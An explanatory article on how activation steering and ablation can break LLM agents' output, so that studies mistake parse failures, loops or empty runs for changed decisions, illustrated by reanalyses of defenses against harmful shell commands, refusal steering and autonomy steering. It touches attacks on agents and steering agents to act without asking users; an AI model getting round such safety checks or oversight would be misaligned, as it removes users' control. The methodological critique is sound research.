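# Broken Output After Steering or Ablation: A Confound in Interpretability Research on AI Agents

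## How an agent acts, and how researchers change it from inside

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or searching the web, by writing text that other software carries out. Interpretability researchers study these agents by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, and watching whether its actions change. Changing the activations can also damage the model's text so that the software finds no usable action in it. A researcher who counts actions can then mistake the damage for a change in behavior. This problem has no settled name, but Walsh and Barkett (2026) use the term "compliance artifacts" in *Representation Without Control*.

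*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for agents that operate a computer through typed shell commands. A detector reads the model's activations before each step, and when it flags the step as harmful, the defense adds a fixed direction to the activations to push the agent away from the attack. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, the attack success rate fell from 73.80% to 16.70%. The share of collapsed outputs, in which the model looped on one phrase or broke off mid-sentence, rose from 2.38% to 28.30%, so the drop in attack success may partly reflect broken output rather than a safer agent.

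A second language model judged safety. It was instructed to mark an output safe if the agent showed any awareness of danger or if it "did not actually perform any concretely dangerous action". A looping output with no readable command meets the second condition. If every collapsed step would otherwise have been an attack, collapse accounts for about half of the 57-point drop. The true share could be higher, because the judge that counted collapses was instructed not to count an output with no action if its last sentence was complete.

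Damage probably does not explain the whole drop in attacks. When Luo and colleagues steered only the last token of the input instead of all of them, attacks still fell to 26.19% and collapse stayed at its unsteered rate of 2.38%. But steering in a random direction also cut attacks, to 40.00%, and they infer that general disturbance of the activations contributes to the effect.

### One step of an agent

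An agent is run by a program called a harness. At each step, the harness assembles a prompt from the task, the descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. The model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A parser, the part of the harness that turns text into structured data, extracts a tool call from the model's text. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the history as an observation, and sends the longer history back to the model. Luo and colleagues write the new context as cₜ = (cₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ), where aₜ is the action the model produces from the previous context cₜ₋₁, and oₜ is the observation the environment returns. Their agent had to write one "Think" field and one "Act" field per turn, and it could only run shell code, answer or finish.

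Many harnesses require the call in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. A valid call might look like this:

```
{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/tmp/report.txt"}}
```

Here is the same call without its last brace:

```
{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "/tmp/report.txt"}
```

A person reads the same request in both. A strict JSON parser raises an error on the second because its object is never closed, and the file stays where it is. Models also make such mistakes without any intervention. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues) gives the example of a web agent that picked a real link on a tourism page but left one closing parenthesis out of the expression that identified it.

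The developer of the harness decides what happens next. The most lenient policy is to return an error message and let the model try again. *FlowMind* (2026), which describes a system for generating workflows, includes the system's recovery prompts. One states that the response was not valid JSON and requests a JSON object with no text around it. Another gives the error, the correct function signature and a retry count. Retries can fully recover a run. In a poker experiment from *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model holding a weak hand twice produced JSON with no action field and then, on the third attempt, a valid fold. The experimenters log retries separately from their measures of risk-taking. This is sensible because, if their program had folded by default after the first failure, the log would have shown the same cautious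 move even though the model had not decided to fold.

Other harnesses repair the text or fill in a choice. The code behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) trims stray text, tries to restore missing braces, and retries up to ten times. If these fail, it can record the default choice "GREEN". The default was never used for the main model in that study, but with a less reliable model, or a steered one, the code would have recorded parse failures as votes for green. A harness can also skip the turn, dropping the call without telling the model, or it can end the run. When Luo and colleagues collected their data, their command-line harness ended the episode if it could not parse or execute an action.

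So the same bad output can appear in the record as a delay, a default choice, a missing turn or an early stop. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports for agent software, concludes that in ordinary failures, too, the model's behavior triggers the problem, the harness shapes the symptom, and neither alone explains it. Even a call that parses can go wrong between the parser and the tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) classes such a divergence as silent when the result returned to the agent shows no sign of an error.

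### Steering and ablation

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a vector of activations called the residual stream passes up the stack, and each layer computes an update from it and adds the result back. The model studied in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) has 40 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. Researchers have found that some properties of text, including truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, correspond roughly to directions in this space. Braun (2025) reviews that evidence in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and argues that a single straight direction is too crude an approximation for many behaviors.

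An intervention is a deliberate change to these activations during a run. Steering adds a direction:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is the direction and α is the steering strength, or dose. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Directional ablation removes a direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v, with v of unit length

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and the ablation formula subtracts that much. Take h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). The formula works only if v has unit length. With v = (2, 0), it would subtract 12 from the first coordinate instead of 3. Researchers also use the word ablation for cruder removals, such as skipping a whole component of a layer.

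Researchers usually find v by running the model on contrasting prompts and subtracting one average activation from the other. Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. One prompt in each pair described a gain or loss as settled, and the other described it as still open. They took the difference at layer 18, then added it to the model's activations while the model answered questions about gambling and investment.

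The formula does not specify the layer, the tokens or the strength, and these choices can determine the result. Yap steered an agent toward acting on its own instead of asking the user. Steering at a strength of 2 while the model read the prompt cut questions to the user from 1.04 per scenario to 0.24. Applying the same vector at the same strength only while the model wrote its output had no statistically detectable effect. Braun notes that high strengths also degrade the text itself.

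Sparse autoencoders also supply directions to test. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Many features seem to correspond to something a person can name, which makes them attractive targets for steering or ablation.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as "this step is harmful", from a weighted sum of activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

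Researchers can combine these tools. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a method that compares how active each feature is on text with the target behavior and on neutral text, then builds a steering direction from the features that differ most. Yap trained probes on the features and converted each probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream. Two of these directions came from the same layer and autoencoder, and their probes were almost equally accurate, with R² (1 is a perfect fit) of 0.792 for eagerness to use tools and 0.795 for risk-taking. Steering toward tool use at strength 3 raised the average number of tool calls per scenario, excluding questions to the user, from 0.30 to 4.00. Steering with the risk-taking direction only suppressed behavior, and Yap concludes that this direction predicts risk-taking without causing it.

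That conclusion may be right, but 70% of scenarios contained no tool call when the agent was steered with the risk direction, compared with 38% without steering. A scenario with no call isn't necessarily broken, since many unsteered scenarios had none either, but Yap uses the percentage as a proxy for lost coherence. If damage caused much of the increase, the experiment provides little evidence about what the direction does in an agent that can still act.

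### From a changed state to a changed action

The inference that researchers want to draw is short. Change an internal state, keep the task and everything else fixed, and compare how often the agent takes some action. If the rate moves, the state helps to cause the action. The step from the moved rate to the cause needs an assumption, that the intervention did not work by damaging the output. Call a run valid if its output can be read as an action of the kind the experiment measures. Then

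Pr(action) = Pr(valid run) × Pr(action | valid run)

A claim about what the agent chooses is about the second factor. An intervention that only breaks outputs lowers the first factor, so the product on the left falls even though the second factor hasn't changed.

The opposite error can occur when the scoring rule looks for the absence of something. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a paper on steering through single neurons, describes a neuron involved in refusals that yields incoherent text when pushed close to the point of collapse. A detector that searches for stock refusal phrases finds none in that text and scores the model as no longer refusing.

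Some results are much harder to fake. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering switched the generated call to a tool that the experimenters had chosen in advance, in 56–78% of held-out tool pairs depending on the model. Broken text would rarely name the right tool by accident. (The experimenters had a different worry, that steering might simply raise the score of the tool's name. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, their direction switched more calls than a direction built to do only that.)

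*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes changing an agent's action at all from changing it to the intended one. The researchers used a suffix that forces an answer to read the model's top choice. Skipping one component of a layer changed that choice in up to 29.2% of cases, which general disruption could explain as well as a specific mechanism could. Transplanting internal states from a run that favored another action changed the choice in 25.0% of cases, and changed it to that other action in 20.8%. The transplant is far better evidence of a specific mechanism, even though it changed slightly fewer choices, because most of those changes were to the intended action.

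Researchers can also make coherence part of the score. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts a steering or ablation intervention as successful only when the behavior changes in the intended direction and the response stays coherent.

### Why agents are more exposed than chat

A parser must read an agent's output before the agent can act, so a small error that a chatbot's reader would overlook, such as a dropped bracket, can prevent the action. Steering can break even a very simple format. When Walsh and Barkett asked a model for only two whole numbers, steering led it to leave one out or add extra ones in a nontrivial fraction of answers.

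An agent also has to get the format right on every turn, and each one is another chance to fail. Earlier turns can determine which runs receive the intervention. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), steering began only after a tool had returned its first result. On 100 problems, 77 GPT-OSS runs reached that point in every condition, and the other 23 ran unsteered.

The environment's reply to a failed call reaches the model only as text in its history, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out, and the model's next action is a response to that text. It may repeat the call, alter it, try another tool or give up. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a case in which nobody had changed the activations. A fault in the software serving gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, left a stray token in the name of a file-reading tool, and the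 harness rejected the call. The model's second attempt went into the channel for private reasoning, where the harness silently ignored it. On the third turn, the model stopped trying to read the file and ran a search. Someone who saw only the actions could conclude that the model prefers searching to reading. Adding a retry step for these errors raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 42% to 64.64%.

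Aghzal and colleagues observe that every action changes the context, so later steps no longer share a baseline. This makes steered and unsteered runs hard to compare after the first few steps. They also found that failures produced by intervention can differ in kind from those researchers set out to explain. Their web agent often invented page elements, such as a plausible search box that did not exist. When they amplified one component of layer 15 tenfold, a valid reference to a page element turned into "VA R-" followed by a one and a string of zeros. Both errors count as hallucinated actions, though only the attempt to use an invented search box looks like part of a plan.

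Steering does not always break an agent. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind the command-line defense, steered three models toward actions that the models' own activations marked as more valuable, in a grid maze and a simulated web shop. In the shop, the rate of invalid actions rose from 0.0% to 1.0% for one model and from 0.1% to 0.4% for another, and fell from 9.7% to 6.2% for the third. The maze rates were all below 0.2%, but they are less informative because the program replaced moves into known walls with the best-scoring legal move before executing them, and only unreadable outputs still counted as invalid.

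## What counts as broken output

Output breakage is the loss of usable output that an intervention causes. A run is broken if it contains no action of the kind the experiment measures, but the same model would have produced one on the same task without the intervention. Researchers can check whether the action is missing by reading the output. They can't observe what the model would otherwise have done, so they have to estimate it from runs without the intervention.

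Suppose an agent has to tidy a folder, and without steering it calls `delete_file` on an old report. If the steered agent calls `archive_file` instead, it has changed its decision. If it deletes the wrong report, it has made an ordinary mistake, which the experiment can still count as a deletion. If it leaves out the call's closing brace and the harness cannot parse it, the output is broken. But if the unsteered agent also leaves out the brace on this task, the steering did not cause the failure.

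A single failed call does not invalidate a whole run, because the agent can retry and recover. In the science game used in *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026), a reply without the label "Action:" gets an error message and uses up a step. The episode ends after ten commands in a row that the game cannot parse, which may leave nothing to measure.

Overall failure rates can hide breakage, because an intervention may also repair runs. Let u be the share of tasks with invalid output before the intervention. If the intervention repairs a fraction r of these and breaks a fraction b of the others, the invalid share becomes

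u' = u(1 − r) + (1 − u)b

With u = 10%, r = 90% and b = 10%, the result is 1% + 9% = 10%. The rate is unchanged, even though the intervention broke one in ten of the tasks that used to work. Comparing the runs task by task would reveal this.

A model that samples its words at random can fail on one run and succeed on the next, which complicates the comparison. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, sampled eight responses to each prompt. To train their detectors of unnecessary and missing tool calls, they kept only prompts on which the model made the error in all eight responses or in none. Repeating the unsteered runs would show how often valid output becomes invalid by chance.

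### Kinds of breakage

A harness can check a tool call in stages. *SpatialCraft* (2026), a paper on agents for spatial reasoning, classifies each failed call by the first check it fails: whether the output parses as one call, the tool exists, the arguments fit the tool, and the tool runs without an error.

A malformed call fails at parsing, for example because it is missing a brace or because the reply contains two calls when only one is allowed. The number of calls counted as malformed depends on the parser. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of very small language models, applied two parsers to the same responses. The lenient parser strips formatting marks and keeps everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, while the strict one parses the whole response as JSON. A reply that puts "Here is the call:" before a valid JSON object passes the lenient check and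 fails the strict one. If steering only makes a model chattier, a strict parser will count the extra text as broken output.

A call can also parse but name something that does not exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives `wipe_disk` as an invented tool and `read_files` as a slightly wrong name for a real one. Its other examples include arguments that the tool does not declare and values of the wrong type, such as an amount of "lots". Steering can produce such calls. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) added a direction that makes models call tools more often. At high strengths, Gemma and gpt-oss named unavailable tools, and these replies still counted as calls because the scoring checked only for the sign that a call had begun.

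Sometimes an agent announces an action, such as "I will now delete the file", but makes no tool call, so the harness has nothing to run. *ASA* (2026), which describes a steering method for tool-calling agents, counts output as a tool call only if it contains a function-call marker, so a plain-language description does not count. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" also contains no call.

A model can loop within a reply, by writing the same phrase over and over, or across replies, by repeatedly sending the same tool call. *SpatialCraft* counts a call as an exact repeat only if its tool, arguments and input state match an earlier attempt and nothing relevant has changed since. By that rule, a coding agent that reruns its tests after editing the code is not looping.

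Harnesses also cap the length of a reply, and a model that reaches the cap stops wherever it is:

```
{"name": "delete_file", "argum
```

A tool call cut off by the token limit looks like a malformed call. An intervention can cause this just by making the model reason for longer, in which case a higher limit would restore the call. The log usually records why generation stopped, which helps distinguish truncated calls from malformed ones.

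The model's raw output is also worth keeping, because other software can damage a tool call. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* examines 426 shell calls that failed with a parse error. In 306 of them, the model had written valid text, but the software delivering it made changes. In 253 of those cases, the software cut the command short. The agent then received an error message about text it had not written.

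The remaining kind is incoherent text, such as a string of word fragments where the agent should have named a file. Coherence is separate from validity, since an agent may write incoherent reasoning before a call that parses, or a fluent paragraph that contains no call.

### Refusals, plain answers and arbitrary calls

Whether a refusal is breakage depends on what the experiment measures. In a study of refusal, a run that ends in a clear refusal is valid. A study of deception might instead measure whether an agent that has lost money on a trade reports truthfully to its manager. An agent that declines to write the report has neither lied nor told the truth, so its run is invalid. If it would have written the report without steering, the refusal is breakage, even if it is fluent and well argued.

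Researchers should still count such refusals separately. If steering against deception makes the agent decline the task in many runs, the direction may be acting on refusal rather than honesty, and grouping refusals with garbled text would hide that. An agent may also refuse in its text but make the tool call anyway. If the claim is about actions, the label should depend on the call, because the harness will execute it.

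Plain-text answers are harder to judge, because using no tool is often right. Ke and colleagues therefore count a call as an error if none of the offered tools suits the request, and a plain answer as an error if a suitable tool was available and necessary. Chen and colleagues told their models that they could use tools but did not have to. Without steering, Qwen3-4B searched for almost none of the obscure facts it was asked about and got 29% of them right. Its decision not to search was poor, but it is a valid outcome in a study of whether models call tools. A reply that contains neither a call nor an answer would count as broken output.

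Other calls fail only when the tool runs. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long everyday tasks, distinguishes these execution errors from calls to tools that don't exist. An agent that calls `delete_file` on a file that is already gone has still chosen to delete it, so the run is valid for a claim about the agent's choices.

The definition misses calls that are well formed but arbitrary. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value of an acceptable form. Among runs in which every call passed validation, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. An intervention inside the model could do similar harm without lowering the validity rate.

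Detecting arbitrary tool calls requires checking whether they still depend on the task. Chen and colleagues checked this in Qwen3-4B, where steering at strength 2 raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 7% to 82%. The steered model sent all its calls on factual questions to the search tool, 99% of those on arithmetic to the calculator, and 90% of those on sorting and dates to Python. Random choice would have sent about a third of the calls for each type of question to each of the three tools, so these calls were not arbitrary.

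Unsteered models also make well-formed mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that models tend to invent plausible values when a user leaves out a required detail. An invented value in a steered run may therefore be a mistake the model would have made without steering.

### Invented page elements

A definition of invalid output can be exact and still group different failures together. The clearest example is *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026), which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as a web agent on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. The study counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. The agent produced 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, and 32.6%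 of them were hallucinated by this definition.

The natural hallucinations mostly looked like reasonable plans for some other website. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, though it could have clicked a "Shop" link. The researchers found that in such cases the provisional predictions in the model's late layers settled on words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore".

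To find the cause of the natural errors, Aghzal and colleagues took steps with valid actions and multiplied by ten the output of one layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. At layer 15, this broke every valid action and produced the "VA R-1000000000" string described earlier. Someone who looked only at the hallucination rate could have concluded that layer 15 controls hallucination. But the natural errors are well formed and strings like this one are not, so Aghzal and colleagues concluded that no single component explains the natural errors.

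Distinguishing well-formed from malformed references helps, but it would miss some of the damage. Amplifying layer 26 turned `interface jsx-326752785 wiki-section bold underlined`, a valid reference to a page element, into `slick-slide slick-current slick-active`, which looks like ordinary page code. A milder intervention on other components changed `job-seekers` to `for-job-seekers`. Both results are readable, but neither resembles a plan to search the site.

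Changing several components together helped little. The best combination tripled the output of all the attention heads (which carry information between tokens) in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Tripling the output of the heads in both layer 22 and layer 27 fixed 5.9% of hallucinated actions but broke 27.6% of valid ones. Because about two-thirds of the actions were originally valid, this second intervention would raise the hallucination rate from 32.6% to about 49%, by the formula above.

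Steering worked much better. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict hallucinations just before the model names a page element, then pushed the activations at layer 17 toward the side the probe classifies as valid. At a strength of 40, this fixed 85.4% of hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of valid ones. At a strength of 80, it fixed none of the hallucinated actions and broke 96.9% of the valid ones.

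With the original mix of actions, steering at 40 would cut the hallucination rate to about 9.5%, and about half of the remaining invalid actions would be ones that steering broke. The fix rate is also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test in which steering fixed 35 of 41 hallucinated actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 93%.

An action counts as fixed if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. Steering may therefore have improved the agent's choice or only made it better at copying an entry. When Aghzal and colleagues replaced the JSON action list with a numbered list and applied the same vector, the fix rate fell to 58.1% while the break rate stayed at 7.0%, which gives some reason to suspect copying. They infer that the direction encodes the list's format as well as the tendency to hallucinate.

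### Failures before any intervention

An invalid-action rate of 30% in a steered agent means little without the rate for the same agent unsteered. Jung and Jung measured the share of actions that ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, could not interpret or apply. Without any change to the models' activations, the share ranged from 20.9% to 45.5% across three models and six prompting methods. Both extremes came from the prompt that asked for an action with no reasoning, the lowest with GPT-4o and the highest with Llama-3.1-8B.

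The rate of broken output can also rise during an episode. For Llama-3.1-8B with one prompting method, it was 14.5% in the first third of each episode, 44.1% in the second and 71.4% in the last. A researcher who steered only in the last third and compared the result with the overall average of 43.3% would see a 28-point increase even if the steering did nothing. The baseline has to come from the same part of the episode as the steered output.

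Unsteered agents can get stuck in ways that look just like steering damage. In one episode, the Llama agent had to make violet paint. It picked up a cup of paint, then sent nine pouring and mixing commands in a row that the game could not parse. Stronger models repeat themselves too. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, measured exact repetition rates of 15.8% for GLM-5.2 and 13.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on long command-line tasks, although the models completed 44% and 50% of those tasks. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports far fewer loops in a different setting, where 34 of 1,080 runs triggered its rule for repeated calls.

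A baseline from one model does not apply to another. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a test of agents with unfamiliar tools, GPT-5 made format errors at difficulty levels where every other model made almost none. Ke and colleagues found that unsteered Qwen3-4B called a tool on 53.4% of prompts that offered no tools, compared with 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. A steered Qwen model that calls nonexistent tools on half of such prompts may therefore be behaving normally, while the same rate in the Llama model would suggest that steering broke it.

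### Classifying a run

The researcher should decide before the experiment which actions to measure and whether refusals and plain answers count. The same rules then apply to runs with and without the intervention. Each run gets the label of the first row that fits. An invalid run counts as broken output if runs without the intervention usually succeed on the same task. If those runs usually fail too, the intervention probably did not cause the failure.

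| Question about the run | Label if yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did a server fault or other software prevent or alter the action? | Outside fault | A wrapper cuts a complete command short |
| Does the run contain a readable action of the kind the experiment measures? | Valid; a different action from the unsteered one is a changed decision if the choice still fits the task | A refusal in a study of refusal; a plain answer in a study of tool use |
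| Does the agent decline the task? | Invalid: refusal | An agent in a study of deception will not write the report |
| Does it repeat a phrase or call although nothing has changed? | Invalid: loop | The same rejected command nine times |
| Did it reach the length limit before completing an action? | Invalid: cut off | A call that stops inside an argument name |
| Is the text where the action should be unreadable? | Invalid: incoherent | "VA R-1000000000" |
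| Does it attempt a call that the parser cannot read? | Invalid: malformed | A missing brace |
| Does the call name a tool, argument or page element that does not exist? | Invalid: nonexistent target | `wipe_disk`; a search box that is not on the page |
| Is there readable text but no call or answer? | Invalid: no action | "I will now delete the file" |

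## When a broken run is scored as a choice

A researcher who has labeled a run invalid still has to decide what to do with it. Leaving it out can bias the result in its own way. Keeping it means giving it a score, usually the same score as a real choice: either "took the action" or "did not take it". The measured rate then depends on how many runs broke:

measured rate = Pr(valid) × Pr(action | valid) + Pr(broken) × k

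Here k is the score of a broken run, 0 if it counts as not taking the action and 1 if it counts as taking it. In this formula, "broken" covers runs that are invalid for any reason, because a scoring program usually treats them all alike.

Suppose an agent has the chance to delete a file in 100 runs without steering and 100 runs with it. Steering breaks many runs but doesn't affect the agent's choice in the others.

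| | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken runs | 2 | 40 | +38 |
| Deletions among valid runs | 49 of 98 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | none |
| Measured rate with k = 0 | 49% | 30% | −19 points |
| Measured rate with k = 1 | 51% | 70% | +19 points |

Steering seems to make the agent more careful with files when k = 0 but less careful when k = 1, even though the transcripts are the same. A significance test does not prevent this error, since 49 out of 100 versus 30 out of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.006, and more runs would make it smaller.

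If b is the share of broken runs and p is the rate among valid runs, the formula becomes p + b(k − p). When p stays the same, the false effect is the increase in b times (k − p), which is 0.38 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.19 in the example. The error is therefore larger when k is further from p. For an action taken in only 2% of valid runs, the same increase in b would shift the measured rate by less than one percentage point if k = 0, but by 37 percentage points if k = 1.

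Breakage can also hide a real effect. Suppose steering raises the deletion rate from 49% to 82%, or 49 of the 60 valid runs. If none of the 40 broken runs is counted as a deletion (k = 0), the measured rate is 49 out of 100, the same as without steering.

### How scoring software sets k

A researcher may set k without meaning to, because it depends on what the scoring program returns when it finds nothing. A program that searches for a deletion sets k = 0 for deletion if it returns "no" when it finds none, and k = 1 for safety if it returns "safe". *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) had agents decide when to spend a limited budget on building a tool and when to pass. If the scoring program in such a test treated a turn with no readable call as a pass, an agent that could no longer write calls would look thrifty.

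Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when they score malformed calls as wrong answers. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the share of malformed output was 30%, 7% and under 1% for different models, a difference that a single accuracy score does not show.

The value of k can also depend on where the output breaks. Chen and colleagues checked only for the marker that opens a tool call, so they scored garbled text without the marker as 0 and a call that became malformed after the marker as 1. At strength 3, Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed calls in the setting where it had used tools most readily before steering. In the comparison across models, the researchers plotted the total call rate next to the rate for each valid tool, which shows how much of the total consists of calls to nonexistent tools.

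Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, scored only the first token of each response. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B to get a vector. They tested this vector in long conversations from a telecom benchmark. Subtracting it removed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A call counted as removed if the first token was no longer the call marker, whether the reply was sensible or garbled, and as produced if the marker appeared, whether or not a usable call followed.

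General damage is unlikely to explain these results, because a random vector of the same size changed only 1.5% and 0.0% of the decisions. The experiment is good evidence about how a call begins, but it does not establish that the steered agent would have taken any action.

### Autonomy scored by the absence of questions

Yap's March 2026 study of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B shows how k = 1 can work in practice. The agent faced 50 scenarios in coding, research, communication and data analysis. It had up to five turns to run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user. The tools returned stored responses instead of live results. Yap built steering vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference) and ran every scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

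The autonomy score was 1 if the agent never asked the user anything and 0 otherwise. A run with no tool calls contains no question, so it would score 1 even if the agent produced only word fragments.

Even without steering, 38% of runs contained no tool call, so at most 62% can have included a question. The abstract's figure of 78% for how often the unsteered model asked for help is a percentage of its tool calls. The results for the autonomy vector, applied to every token, were as follows.

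| Strength | Questions to the user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Breakage cannot explain the result at strength 2. Questions nearly disappeared, but other calls rose sevenfold and fewer runs were empty. Yap's published effect sizes are consistent with 27 unsteered runs and 46 steered runs that contained no question. Of these, 19 unsteered and 15 steered runs were empty, so the agent acted without asking in 8 unsteered runs and 31 steered runs. That is a large change in behavior, though from only 50 scenarios.

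The agent made no calls at strength 5 or 10, and every one of these runs gets an autonomy score of 1. The drop in questions is also the largest in the table, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread) of −0.89, compared with −0.76 at strength 2. Anyone who recorded only questions would have concluded that the agent became most autonomous at the strengths where it stopped working. Yap avoided this mistake by also reporting other calls and empty runs, and describes the result as a collapse.

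The risk vector is a less obvious case. In Yap's summary of the best condition for each trait, questions fell (d = −0.51), other calls did not change (d = 0.00) and 70% of runs were empty. Yap lists this vector as a failure, but also compares all five vectors at strength 2 using the autonomy score. In that comparison, the risk and persistence vectors both reach d = 1.29, above the autonomy vector's 0.94. The score would give d = 1.29 if none of the 50 steered runs contained a question.

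Yap takes this comparison as evidence that all five vectors act on one underlying "agency axis", the tendency to act rather than defer to the user. For the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, a rise in other tool calls independently supports this claim (d = 1.00, 0.62 and 0.75). For the risk and persistence vectors, other calls rose by amounts too small to detect (d = 0.26 and 0.25), and the runs had fewer turns. The share of calls that ran code or wrote files also rose (d = 0.40 and 0.47), but neither result would pass the paper's correction for multiple tests. Most of the evidence that these two vectors increase agency is therefore the absence of questions, which broken runs would also produce.

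Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts behavior without causing it, and supports this by comparing it with the tool-use direction from the same layer. The tool-use direction is almost the same length (23.84 against 22.45) and nearly at right angles to the risk direction (cosine −0.017). This makes it hard to attribute the lack of a causal effect to the wrong layer, an oversized vector or overlap with tool use. But it does not rule out that the risk direction disrupts tool calling before any change in risk-taking can show. Yap measured risk-taking as a share of tool calls, so when 70% of the 50 runs have no calls, only 15 can be measured.

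According to the limitations section, the autonomy and deference scores are mirror images because both depend on whether the agent asked a question, and 50 scenarios are enough to detect only large effects. The section recommends richer scoring by a judge model, but it does not discuss the effect of empty runs on the autonomy score.

Empty runs are an imperfect sign of breakage, because they may include good answers in plain text. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents under disturbances, classifies errors from the raw output before parsing. Its categories show that an empty list of calls can come from a blank output, a refusal or a remark such as "It seems the tool timed out".

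A broken run can also contain many calls, so a low share of empty runs doesn't show that the output is intact. Steering toward tool use at strength 3 left only 26% of runs empty and raised other calls to 4.00 per run. The effect size of that rise was only 0.39, so the number of calls must have varied enormously between runs. The published figures imply that at least one run contained more than 40 calls within its five turns, which looks more like a loop than a stronger preference for tools.

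### Failures counted as resistance

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, from September 2026, explicitly uses k = 0. In its arithmetic test, an agent computes an expression with a code executor whose output the researchers have altered. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent gives an altered number as its final answer. The denominator includes every scheduled run, and 237 parse failures and 26 API errors count as non-adoptions.

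The 263 failures are about 1% of the 25,200 such runs in the main experiment (14 models, 300 problems, three repetitions and two sizes of error). Because the average adoption rate is about 30%, scoring the failures as 0 lowers the overall rate by only about 0.3 points.

It matters far more in the steering experiment. The researchers computed the average difference between activations after an altered result and after a correct one, then added this direction to make the agent treat results as suspect. They tested three models on 100 new problems. Their table lists adoption rates alongside failures, which are runs without a complete answer that the program could grade.

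For GPT-OSS-20B, adoption fell from 46% without steering to 31% at strength 1, while failures rose from 23% to 41%. Scoring failures as adoptions would turn the fall into a slight rise, from 69% to 72%. Without knowing what the failed runs would have done, we can't tell whether steering raised or lowered adoption.

The denominator also included the 23 GPT-OSS runs in which no tool result arrived and steering therefore never began. Including them dilutes the effect. A drop of 15 runs is 15 percentage points out of 100 runs, but 19.5 points out of the 77 that steering could affect. Restricting the analysis to these 77 is fair, because steering that has not begun cannot influence which runs receive a result.

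The 23 unsteered runs also help explain the drop. With correct tool results and no steering, GPT-OSS answered all 100 problems correctly, so it must have solved these 23 without a tool result. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same 23 runs should end the same way in every condition. If so, all the adoptions and failures came from the other 77. Among those with a gradable answer, the adoption rate was 46 of 54 (85%) without steering and 31 of 36 (86%) at strength 1.

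On this reconstruction, the entire fall in adoption coincides with the rise in failures. That doesn't prove that steering left the agent's trust in the tool unchanged, because the failures may have occurred mainly in one kind of run. Distrust may even have caused them. The steering experiment allowed only 300 tokens per turn, and a model that doubts a number may recalculate it until it hits the limit. Rerunning the failed problems with a higher limit would test this.

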